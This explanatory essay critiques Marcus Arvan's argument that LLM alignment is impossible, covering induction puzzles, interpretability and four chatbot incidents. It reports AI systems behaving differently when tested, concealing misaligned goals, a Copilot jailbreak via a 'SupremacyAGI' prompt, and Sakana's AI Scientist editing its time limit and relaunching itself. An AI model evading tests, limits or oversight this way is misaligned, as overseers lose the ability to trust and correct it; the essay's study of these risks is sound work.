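# Marcus Arvan's 2025 Scientific American essay on why AI cannot be aligned

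## What does the essay claim, and how does it differ from the journal paper?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argued in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that work on AI alignment cannot succeed. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values or intentions. Researchers work on it because training shapes the behaviour of large language models (LLMs) only indirectly. LLMs, which underlie ChatGPT and similar chatbots, are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scientific American published the essay as an opinion piece on 27 January 2025, under the subheading "AI 'alignment' is a buzzword, not a feasible safety goal".

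Arvan was then an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Tampa in Florida. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, now lists Arvan as a full professor there and chair of Philosophy and Religion. According to the University of Tampa's *Meet Marcus* page, Arvan received a doctorate from the University of Arizona in 2008. The page lists moral and political theory first among Arvan's specialties, followed by the philosophy of mind and of AI.

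An earlier paper by Arvan, *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), divided possible moral machines into three types: those that follow moral rules without understanding them as people do, those that understand them but correct for human error, and those with a human-like moral psychology. It argued that each type brings its own problems of control and alignment. Human-like machines would plausibly deserve rights, which leads to what Arvan called the New Control Problem of how people and such machines could exert a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. Arvan left open whether it can be solved.

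### The essay's argument

The Scientific American essay begins with a series of incidents, from Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot to a Google chatbot that told a user to die. Arvan writes that developers promised better training and more safety research, but the misbehaviour continued. He asks why the problem had not been fixed when spending on AI research and development was heading for more than $250 billion in 2025. ThatKind of total supports his argument less than it seems to, because it covers AI as a whole. Arvan doesn't say how much of it goes to safety, so a reader cannot tell from it how much effort has gone into solving the problem.

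Arvan argues that researchers are attempting the impossible, and his first reason is scale. People can type any prompt and put an LLM into any number of situations, so the number of functions it could learn is, for practical purposes, infinite. A function here is a rule that leads from situations to behaviour. The learned function is the rule a model actually acquires in training, which may not be the one its developers intended. To be sure that a model is aligned, researchers would have to know what its learned function will produce under all the conditions it may meet.

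They have two ways of finding out. Safety testing means observing a model under chosen conditions, including "red teaming", where testers try to provoke misbehaviour. Interpretability research tries to establish what a model has learned, often by examining its internal workings. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, traces how the model's artificial neurons and their connections produce its behaviour. Arvan objects that the evidence from both testing and interpretability research covers only a tiny subset of the situations that could arise.

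The missing situations include the ones that matter most. No LLM has ever held power over humanity, for example by controlling critical infrastructure, so no test has covered that case. Researchers can have a model simulate such control and hope that it would behave the same way in reality. Arvan argues that this extrapolation can never be reliable. He illustrates the point with two rules about telling the truth that agree on every observation until a set date and differ afterward.

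Arvan argues that developers can't avoid the difficulty by building in a good goal, such as doing what human beings prefer, because a goal that sounds benign can be interpreted in ways nobody wanted. He takes two examples from films. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, machines keep people in a virtual reality by offering them a subconscious choice about whether to stay. In *I, Robot*, an AI tries to enslave people to protect them from one another. On Arvan's account, developers learn which interpretation a model has acquired only once it misbehaves.

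After this argument about the limits of evidence, Arvan adds a claim about strategy. He says that LLMs recognise when people are testing them, and that they deceive and hide their capacities even after safety training. A system with misaligned goals would do best to conceal them, so people would probably discover the misalignment only after it had done harm. This claim depends on facts about present-day models in a way that the earlier argument does not. If LLMs could not recognise a test, the claim would fail, but the point about extrapolation would stand.

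There is also some tension between the two parts. Arvan's evidence that LLMs recognise tests and deceive people comes from watching LLMs, but the essay's main thesis is that watching LLMs cannot reliably reveal what they have learned. Arvan could answer that one lie is enough to refute the hypothesis that a model never lies, while no number of true statements can establish it. That is fair, but it does not obviously cover "LLMs know when they are being tested", which is a general claim about what these systems have learned rather than a report of particular lapses.

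Arvan also conflates two dangers. The first is that a model has already learned a rule that will produce bad behaviour later. The thesis about evidence depends only on this danger. The second is that a model may learn a misaligned concept later, perhaps at the moment it gains power. Training sets a chatbot's parameters, and these numbers normally stay fixed while people talk to it, so the second danger mostly arises when developers train the model further or let it build up a memory.

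The essay ends with a remedy. Arvan thinks "adequately aligned" behaviour from LLMs can come about only in the way societies get tolerable behaviour from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and correct offenders. He closes by warning that researchers, legislators and the public may convince themselves that safe LLMs are within reach.

### Chess, parameters and prompts

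Arvan illustrates the scale of the problem by comparing LLMs with chess. He writes that chess has 10^40 possible legal moves and between 10^111 and 10^123 total moves, more than there are atoms in the universe. Neither figure can be a count of moves, because a chess move takes a piece from one square to another, and a board of 64 squares has only 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of squares. For many of those pairs, no piece can make the move.

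The smaller figure is about right for legal positions, the arrangements of pieces that can arise in play, which estimates usually put between 10^40 and 10^45. The larger range is too big for positions even if illegal ones are counted. Each square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black, so there are at most 13^64 arrangements, or about 10^71. The larger range does fit the number of whole games. If a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts 40 moves a side, there are 30^80 possible games, or about 10^118. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so the comparison with atoms holds for games but not for legal positions.

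The figures for ChatGPT are less reliable. Arvan writes that it "appears" to have about 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters. The parameter count is an outside estimate that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not confirmed. The company reported 175 billion parameters, exactly a tenth as many, for its 2020 model GPT-3, and did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023. ChatGPT has also run on a series of models of different sizes.

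The neuron count is probably wrong, though Arvan's argument doesn't depend on it. Together, the neuron and parameter counts would allow each neuron fewer than 18 parameters. By the dimensions OpenAI published for GPT-3, each unit that researchers would normally call a neuron has 12,288 incoming connections, and the model has fewer than five million such units.

More depends on the word "uncountably", which the essay applies to both possible prompts and possible situations. In mathematics, a set is uncountable if no list, even an endless one, could include all its members. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are the standard example. The set of possible prompts, however, is countable. An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts 1,000 tokens long, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible prompts. If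 prompts could be any length, there would be infinitely many, but one could still list them by length and then alphabetically. Considering situations instead of prompts doesn't change this much, because a situation can affect an LLM's output only through the tokens that reach it.

The correction makes no practical difference to testing, and Arvan is right that nobody can test a model exhaustively. A machine that had run a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27, a negligible fraction of 10^5000.

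It may make a difference for the functions. A model with 1.75 trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, a number with more than eight trillion digits. With everything else about the system held fixed, it can implement no more functions than that. But there are at least 2^(10^5000) conceivable rules for responding to 10^5000 prompts, so a model of this size could not learn the overwhelming majority of the rules that a philosopher can describe. The rules it could learn are still far too many to check one by one, so this limit does not make verification feasible. It does mean that one cannot count every describable rule as something the model might have learned.

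A large number of possibilities also doesn't make knowledge impossible by itself. A programmer doesn't have to play through 10^118 games to establish that a chess program never makes an illegal move, because the code that checks legality is short enough to read. Arvan's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that nobody can read an LLM in this way. The journal paper argues for this premise, while the essay more or less assumes it.

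### The paper in *AI & Society*

The paper is titled *"Interpretability" and "alignment" are fool's errands*, and its subtitle describes it as a proof that controlling misaligned LLMs is the best people can hope for. It appears in *AI & Society*, volume 40, issue 5, pages 3769 to 3784. The computer science bibliography dblp dates that volume's first three issues to January, February and March 2025 (*AI & Society, Volume 40*, 2025), so the fifth came out after the essay. Since Arvan was already calling the paper recent and peer-reviewed in January, the journal had evidently accepted it well before it appeared in an issue.

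Arvan's abstract sets out the argument section by section:

- **Sections 2 and 3** supply the premise about reading. Because LLMs are so complex, researchers have to work out a model's learned functions largely by observing its outputs and the behaviour of its network.
- **Sections 4 to 7** argue that observation cannot settle the matter. For every aligned function that the data seem to confirm, there is an infinitely larger number of misaligned, time-limited functions that fit the same data equally well. A time-limited function matches the intended rule until some date or condition and departs from it afterwards.
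- **Section 8** concludes that nobody can reliably infer that an LLM, or any subcomponent of one, has learned any particular function before the relevant future conditions arrive.
- **Section 9** turns this into a claim about probability: at every moment, and however much evidence has accumulated, misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment.

Because the first step includes the word "largely", the later steps would not automatically apply to any part of a model that researchers could read directly, as the programmer reads the legality check. The mention of subcomponents in Section 8 also matters, because interpretability researchers usually study a model piece by piece. In the essay, Arvan dismisses the AI company Anthropic's claim to have "mapped the mind" of an LLM by isolating millions of concepts inside it. That dismissal depends on the point about subcomponents, which the essay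 omits.

Arvan also doesn't name the paper's philosophical puzzles in the essay. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper rests on four well-known ones: the underdetermination of theory by evidence (the same evidence can fit incompatible hypotheses), Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction, the theory-ladenness of observation, and the rule-following paradox that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the magazine, Arvan explains the argument through chess and the two films. Arvan had already used one of them, *I, Robot*, in 2022 to show how an AI with rules and logic, but without a human grasp of morality, could reason its way to enslaving humanity "for our own good". In the essay, Arvan uses the same plot to argue that developers cannot tell beforehand which interpretation of a goal a model has learned.

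Underdetermination does not require size, since two rules can agree on all past data and differ tomorrow even for a light switch. The essay obscures this by replacing the paper's old puzzles with a chess comparison, which suggests that LLMs cannot be verified because they are so large. In the paper, complexity only forces researchers to rely on observation, and the puzzles supply the rest of the argument. A reader who knows where the argument comes from will want to ask whether it would also rule out knowledge of light switches. The essay gives a newcomer little reason to ask this.

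The two pieces also differ in how much they claim, though neither is consistently bolder. The essay omits the paper's strongest claim, that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. It claims instead that if LLMs were misaligned, people would probably find out too late. It also mentions an infinite number of "aligned and misaligned goals" that fit the same test data, but it doesn't suggest that there are more of one kind than the other, so it doesn't follow that either is more probable. Someone who had read only the essay could reasonably conclude that a given chatbot may be aligned and that nobody can tell, whereas according to the paper it is almost certainly misaligned.

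Elsewhere in the essay, Arvan claims more than his argument supports. In the paper's abstract, he says that *reliably* aligning LLMs is impossible. In the essay he often omits "reliably", writing that safe, interpretable, aligned LLMs "can never be achieved" and that whenever researchers think they are getting closer, "they're not". But if no evidence can show which function a model has learned, then no evidence of that kind can show that the researchers have failed, either. His argument implies at most that Anthropic cannot know whether its map is accurate. Arvan appeals to the proof six times in the essay but sets out only one piece of it, the pair of rules about telling the truth, so the case for impossibility has to rest on the paper.

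## Does the argument prove that alignment is impossible?

In the Scientific American essay, Arvan's first rule is "tell humans the truth". His second is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. If researchers had asked a model a million questions during 2025 and received a million truthful answers, they could not have told from those answers which rule it followed. Arvan is right that another million questions would not have helped, because both rules require truthful answers until that date.

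### Grue and quus

Arvan adapted the pair from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman supposes that every emerald examined before some time *t* has been green, which seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. He then invents the word "grue", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore also grue, so the same observations seem to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But that hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue. With odd enough words, any prediction can be given the same apparent support.

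A natural objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman replies that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

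*The meaning paradox* (2020), a university course handout, explains a similar example from arithmetic in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both operations. Defining addition as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them doesn't help, because the sceptic can reply that "counting" meant "quonting", which makes an exception for large heaps.

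Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what a person meant by "plus", even if we could look inside the person's mind. It may be just as unclear whether an LLM "means" plus, but safety doesn't depend on that. Once training is over, the model's parameters determine how likely each response to a given prompt is, and anyone can test what it does with 68 + 57. So there is a fact about which function the model learned. But nobody can test every prompt, which is why Goodman's puzzle is closer to what Arvan needs.

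LLMs do sometimes learn something like quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found that language models added numbers almost perfectly up to the lengths they had trained on, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier research let models add somewhat longer numbers, but none eliminated the collapse. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of tests doesn't establish that a model has acquired the general rule, which is Arvan's point on a smaller scale. Still, the models failed on numbers just longer than those in their training data, where one would have looked first, and the researchers found the failure by testing longer sums. That problem is much more tractable than a rule that could switch at any moment.

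### What happened on 1 January 2026

The date in Arvan's example has passed, and no LLM gained power over humanity that night. If the date alone triggers the lying, every truthful answer since then is evidence against a model having learned this rule, but only weak evidence, because a model that lies to achieve its goals need not lie about the capital of France. If the lying also requires power, the condition for lying has never been met, and evidence from 2026 is as useless as evidence from 2025. Either way, Arvan can substitute a later date, and the paper's claim covers every point in time.

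However, an LLM has no clock of its own and can get the date only from its input, so a date is a strange trigger for it. Testers who worry about how a model will behave in 2030 can tell it that the year is already 2030, which they can't do with emeralds.

Power is harder to fake, but if a simulated power grid sent a model with fixed parameters exactly the same input as a real one, the model would give each possible response the same probability in both cases. It can behave differently only if something in its input distinguishes the real grid from the simulation.

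Santos-Grueiro (2026) derived a bound from this observation in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let *I* be the amount of information that a model's input carries about whether the model is in a test or in real use. The probability of any given response can then differ between the two by at most √(2*I*), so the difference is zero if the input carries no such information. For example, if *I* is 0.005 nats (about 0.69 nats would identify a test with certainty), the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, and the probability of any response could be at most ten percentage points higher in real use than in testing.

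Ten points is not very comforting if the response is catastrophic, and an LLM that really controlled a country's infrastructure would probably receive much stronger clues than this. But the bound does give testers a goal, which is to make tests harder to tell from real use.

The main theorem in the same paper is close to a formal version of Arvan's argument. It assumes that evaluators observe a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to signs that they are being tested, and that two hypotheses about a model agree on everything the evaluators observe but differ elsewhere. It follows, mainly from the last assumption, that no test of behaviour can identify which hypothesis is true.

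Santos-Grueiro also showed that an LLM can learn a rule of this kind. After ordinary fine-tuning, the small model Llama-3.2-3B complied when its prompt contained explicit signs of a test and behaved differently when the signs were only implicit. The experiment does not show that such rules arise when nobody is trying to produce them. Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

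### Infinitely many rivals

Arvan's argument could support any of three conclusions: that nobody can verify alignment with certainty, that misalignment is more probable than alignment, or that alignment is impossible. The paired rules show that tests of behaviour cannot provide certainty. Goodman thought this was true of all prediction. He wrote that "the sufficient answer" to how people know that particular predictions will come true "is that we don't know any such thing".

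The argument doesn't prove that alignment is impossible. It requires "tell humans the truth" to be one of the rules that fit the evidence, so it can hardly show that no model has learned that rule. A model could be aligned by luck, even if nobody could tell.

That leaves probability. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the paper's step from infinitely many misaligned functions to probable misalignment fails.

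Suppose a model gives evidence of its honesty once a day. Before the first day, we assign a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis "always truthful". For each positive whole number *k*, we assign 2^-(*k*+1) to the hypothesis "truthful through day *k*, then lies". These rivals get 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to the other 1/2.

Now suppose the model is truthful for ten days. This refutes every rival that predicted a lie by then. The survivors are the hypotheses on which the lying starts on day 11 or later, and their original probabilities add up to 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/1,024. The probability of "always truthful" is now

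(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/1,024) = 512/513,

or about 99.8%. After twenty days it is above 99.999%. Infinitely many misaligned hypotheses still fit all the data, as they always will, but between them they have almost no probability left.

Anyone who assigns probabilities to infinitely many rivals has to give most of them very little, because they can't all have the same positive probability without the total exceeding 1. One might still object that these starting probabilities favour honesty. Arvan could choose numbers that favour misalignment, but then his conclusion would follow from that choice rather than from the infinite number of rivals.

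The counting is also less one-sided than the paper suggests, because infinitely many aligned rules fit the data too. For example, a model could always tell the truth but switch from British to American spelling on day *k*, and there is one such rule for every *k*.

The result is very different if there are only two hypotheses, "always truthful" with a probability of 0.9 and "truthful until it gains power" with a probability of 0.1. Both predict a truthful answer every day until the model has power, so the odds stay at nine to one no matter how long we observe its behaviour before then. In the earlier example each day eliminated a rival hypothesis, but here the only test that could eliminate one is giving the model power, which nobody wants to do.

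Arvan is still right that if a misaligned rule depends on a condition that testers can neither bring about nor convincingly imitate, good behaviour in tests is no reason to think the rule less likely. A 10% chance of misaligned behaviour may well be too high for a system that runs critical infrastructure, and a long record of good answers does not lower it. But the argument does not establish whether the chance is 10%, 60% or one in a million. Researchers have to estimate that from what they know about how models learn.

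### Would the argument defeat all induction?

Underdetermination also affects predictions about light switches, bridges and vaccines. If it alone made reliable predictions about LLMs impossible, it would make reliable predictions about anything impossible.

Goodman did not draw that conclusion from grue, and wrote that "we are well aware which of the two incompatible predictions is genuinely confirmed". The riddle was to say what makes "green" a better basis for prediction than "grue". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises Goodman's rather pessimistic answer that "green" is entrenched in people's practices of classifying and justifying, perhaps only by historical accident. Others have looked for a firmer answer. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, treats the riddle as a question about how scientists choose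 between competing models. None of these responses abandons the view that the evidence favours green emeralds.

The objection also applies to Arvan's own remedy of policing and deterrence. The evidence that deterrence works comes from the past, so it fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working in 2030 just as well as the hypothesis that it will keep working. If time-limited hypotheses like this make safety testing worthless, they also make the evidence for deterrence worthless.

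Arvan could reply that LLMs are a special case. People have dealt with emeralds and with one another for thousands of years, and chemistry and biology help explain why both are fairly stable. People have known LLMs for only a few years, and the situation that matters most, a model with real power, has never occurred. This reply is reasonable and probably the best one available, but with it the argument would no longer prove that alignment is impossible. How far evidence about one situation carries over to another is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from model to model and improve with research.

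Arvan could also say that the remedy relies less on prediction than testing does, because police can act after something has gone wrong. Kripke's answer to the sceptic gives this some support. As Barman and colleagues explain, Kripke thought that a community's continuing practice of correction makes an answer correct. They point out that a speaker stays subject to that practice, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments. That seems a good reason to keep monitoring models after release, though monitoring would not help much if the first failure were irreversible.

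### Does training favour simple functions?

A different objection is that training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on networks small enough that the possible functions could be counted explicitly. Each network had to learn a rule that assigns yes or no to each of the 128 strings of seven bits, so there were 2^128 possible rules.

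The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the strings, which left 2^64 rules, or about 2 × 10^19, that fit the training data perfectly. Nearly all of these rules are useless for the 64 strings left out of training, so a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on those strings. The trained networks did much better, at least when the rule they had to learn was fairly simple.

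Mingard and colleagues traced this to how networks represent functions. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, but the probability that a network with random parameters expresses a particular function falls exponentially with that function's complexity, and the two effects roughly cancel. When the researchers weakened this bias towards simple functions by changing how they set the initial parameters, the networks generalised worse. The numbers don't carry over to LLMs, which are far larger, but the experiment shows that one cannot infer what a network has probably learned by counting the functions that fit its training data.

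A preference for simple functions should count against "tell the truth until you gain power", because it looks like "tell the truth" with an extra clause. Goodman's followers will object that simplicity depends on the language one uses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants this in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), but adds that concepts defined "against the grain of the world" can be expected to produce bad predictions. For neural networks, what counts as simple is at least partly an empirical question, because researchers can measure which functions a given design favours.

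However, a preference for simple rules doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose people reward a model for answers that seem true to them. The rule "say whatever the raters will believe" fits all of the training data, while "tell the truth" doesn't fit the cases where the raters were wrong. The misaligned rule's advantage here doesn't depend on infinitely many possibilities or a secret date. Arvan's worry about misinterpreted goals is strongest in examples like this, where it rests on a claim about what training rewards.

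Some researchers think such worries are overdone for systems trained to imitate humans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a very advanced system of this kind would threaten humanity with extinction, including one that appeals to simplicity. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that chatbots are safe, because chatbots are also trained with rewards for particular results.

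### Does it help to look inside?

In the example with power, the odds stayed at nine to one because all the evidence was about behaviour, and two models can behave identically but work differently inside. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this point about networks that do equally well on their training data, and conclude that standard testing cannot provide assurances of safety. They want researchers to study how the data shape a network's internal structure.

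Evidence from inside the model could change this probability. A model that lies once it has power needs some mechanism that detects power and changes its answers. Suppose, again for illustration, that inspectors would find this mechanism in 80% of the models that had it and never raise a false alarm. If they inspected a model and found nothing, the probability of the conditional rule would fall from 10% to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2%. That is a much larger drop than ten thousand days of truthful answers could produce, though it still leaves some doubt. However, it is hard to know how often the inspectors would miss the mechanism.

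Interpretability was at an early stage when Arvan dismissed it. The study his essay mentions is Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, published in 2024. Single neurons in an LLM are hard to interpret because each helps represent many concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons. Anthropic used dictionary learning, a method that looks for patterns of neuron activity, or "features", that recur in many contexts. It extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English, Japanese or a picture. Others responded to bugs in computer code or to conversations about keeping secrets.

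The researchers then changed the strength of individual features. When they amplified the bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strongly activated a feature associated with scam emails, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. These interventions are better evidence than observation alone because they show that the features help cause the model's behaviour.

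Arvan wrote that Anthropic had "accomplished no such thing" as mapping a mind. He is right if he means that the study did not verify the model's alignment, but Anthropic had not said that it did. The company called the result "a rough conceptual map" and said that the features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, that finding all of them with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model took, and that knowing the features does not reveal how the model uses them. If Arvan means that the researchers learned nothing about what the model had learned, the bridge experiment makes that hard to believe.

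Since then, some leading interpretability researchers have become more modest about what they expect to achieve. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who once thought interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour were likely to provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. Nanda cited practical problems, such as errors in the best available tools, and concluded that developers should combine several imperfect methods. This view is close to Arvan's pessimism about reliability, but it doesn't depend on a proof and it leaves room for partial progress. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and toward problems where they could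 measure whether their methods helped.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that its interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in actual incidents.

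*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that tries to turn a model's internal activity directly into text. The researchers trained one copy of an LLM to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't mention it. They also tried the method on a deliberately misaligned model, and automated investigators did better with it than without it. Trials like this can be used to estimate how often inspectors miss something, provided that planted misalignment resembles the kind that arises by itself. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly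 reward faithful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

Researchers still disagree about how far interpretability can go. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match internal patterns to everyday psychological categories are too fragile to use without severe tests of behaviour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata suggests as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this holds up, it will weaken Arvan's premise that LLMs are too complex to read, although understanding most of a model's neurons individually would still not rule out a dangerous rule in how they work together.

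## What happened in the incidents the essay cites, and what do they show?

A model's record in actual use is important evidence if tests and inspection leave some doubt about which rule it has learned. Arvan opens the essay with four incidents from 2023 and 2024 as a sign that developers keep failing to control LLMs. All four happened, but he gets some details wrong and leaves out what people had typed beforehand, which explains much of the model's behavior in two of the cases.

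### Sydney, February 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. "Sydney" was the chatbot's internal codename, which users soon got it to reveal. Arvan writes that Sydney threatened to kill an Australian philosophy professor, release a deadly virus and steal nuclear codes. His account combines conversations with two different people.

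The professor was Seth Lazar of the Australian National University. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* quotes the chatbot telling Lazar "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before it deleted its messages, which Lazar had captured in a screen recording. The death threat, which that quote doesn't contain, seems to come from another exchange that Lazar posted. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #1*, a roundup from the same month, says the chatbot threatened in that exchange to hunt down and kill users.

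The virus and the nuclear codes came up in a two-hour conversation on 14 February between Sydney and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. Fox News reported that Roose had asked whether Sydney had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the parts of themselves that people suppress. By thezvi's account, Roose then asked which destructive acts might hypothetically satisfy such a self, and kept pushing until the answers included stealing nuclear codes. The answers were lurid, but the question invited them, and they threatened nobody in particular. But Sydney also declared its love for Roose and insisted that his marriage was unhappy, which he hadn't asked for.

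Microsoft's explanation, in *The new Bing & Edge*, was that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said this copying took "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it. Arvan reports that developers responded by calling for better training to give users "more fine-tuned control". The quoted words are from Microsoft's post, but they describe a control over the chatbot's style that Microsoft might give users, and the post does not mention training.

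Sydney's training probably was the problem, though. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, whose model Microsoft was using, had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing to integrate it without more training. One commenter argued that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The commenter later added that this had been confirmed. OpenAI had used the method on ChatGPT. If Microsoft did skip it, Sydney's behavior is weak evidence about how well the method works.

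Nobody reported a physical injury. The chatbot had called Marvin von Hagen, a German student, a potential threat after he published its rules. He told TIME that he didn't feel at risk yet because the tool could do so little, but that he was "scared in the long term". Microsoft soon limited chats to five messages.

### Copilot, February 2024

A year later Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, told a user that it could unleash an "army of drones, robots, and cyborgs". Arvan quotes the threat without the prompt. According to The Daily Dot's *'I can unleash my army of cyborgs'* (2024), people had found that they could set off such replies by telling Copilot its name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required all humans to worship it. MacDailyNews' *Microsoft AI demands to be worshipped* (2024) reproduces a circulating version of the prompt, in which the user complains of being "legally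 required to answer your questions and worship you". The user who received the drone threat had just refused to worship Copilot, which cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024" and continued the story the prompt had started.

Microsoft called this "an exploit, not a feature" and said it had added precautions. IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* describes a reporter trying the same prompt and getting an ordinary, friendly assistant. Microsoft may have blocked the prompt by then, or the prompt may have worked only some of the time.

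There was no army of drones, and nobody reported being hurt. A less dramatic but much more worrying conversation took place the same week. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, report that Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether to "end it all". Copilot first said no, then wrote that maybe Fraser had nothing to live for and added a devil emoji. Microsoft said that users had deliberately written the prompts behind the reported replies to get past its safety systems. Fraser denied using any trick. A person in real danger could easily have typed the same question, so this exchange would have supported Arvan's case better than the one he chose.

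### The AI Scientist, August 2024

The AI Scientist is a program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that uses LLMs to do machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, edits and runs the code for an experiment, and writes up the results as a paper. Arvan writes that it "rewrote its own code to bypass time constraints".

Sakana's paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), gives a more modest account. When an experiment ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone stepped in, and in another it saved so many copies of its progress that they filled nearly a terabyte. Sakana blamed its own set-up, which had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that the program was barely isolated from the computer it ran on. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later paper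 that retells the story, says that the program ran in a "controlled sandbox".

The phrase "its own code" is also ambiguous. The system edited files for the experiment, which was its job, and did not alter the LLM that powered it. One version of the Ars Technica report, quoted on Slashdot, describes the system as "modifying its own code". The version in CIRICS's *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code* describes it as "attempting to modify its own experiment code", which is closer to the account in Sakana's paper.

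The system also openly described what it was doing. In one of the edits that Sakana published, it wrote that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed raising the limit or handling the timeout in some other way. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody had instructed it to leave the limit alone, and an inexperienced programmer might well have done the same. The edit is still a small example of an important problem, in which a system treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. The other two runs used up some storage and required some manual intervention, and nobody reported any harm.

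### Gemini, November 2024

The Gemini case is the hardest of the four to explain away. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults. The chatbot replied that he was "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* gives the reply in full.

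Arvan quotes the message accurately but dates it to December, though the month doesn't affect his argument. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024), a news report of 18 November, dates the conversation to 13 November. Arvan may have relied on later coverage, such as Francis's *Can You Trust Google's Gemini AI Chatbot for Academic Research?* (2024), published on 12 December.

In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, Reddy says he was asking Gemini how to prevent elder abuse and that nothing he typed "should've warranted that response". He had not asked it to play a part. Information Age's *Please die: Google's AI abuses grad student* adds that the message followed a question about parentless households in the United States. Google told CBS News that LLMs sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this response had broken its policies and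 that Google had acted to prevent similar ones. It told Information Age that the incident appeared to be isolated.

The message was clear, so "non-sensical" doesn't describe it very well, and Google did not explain why Gemini had produced it. This is the only one of the four cases in which someone described lasting distress. Reddy had trouble sleeping for days and spoke of "a sort of post-traumatic stress". His sister worried about what the message might have done to someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm.

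### Open and hidden misbehaviour

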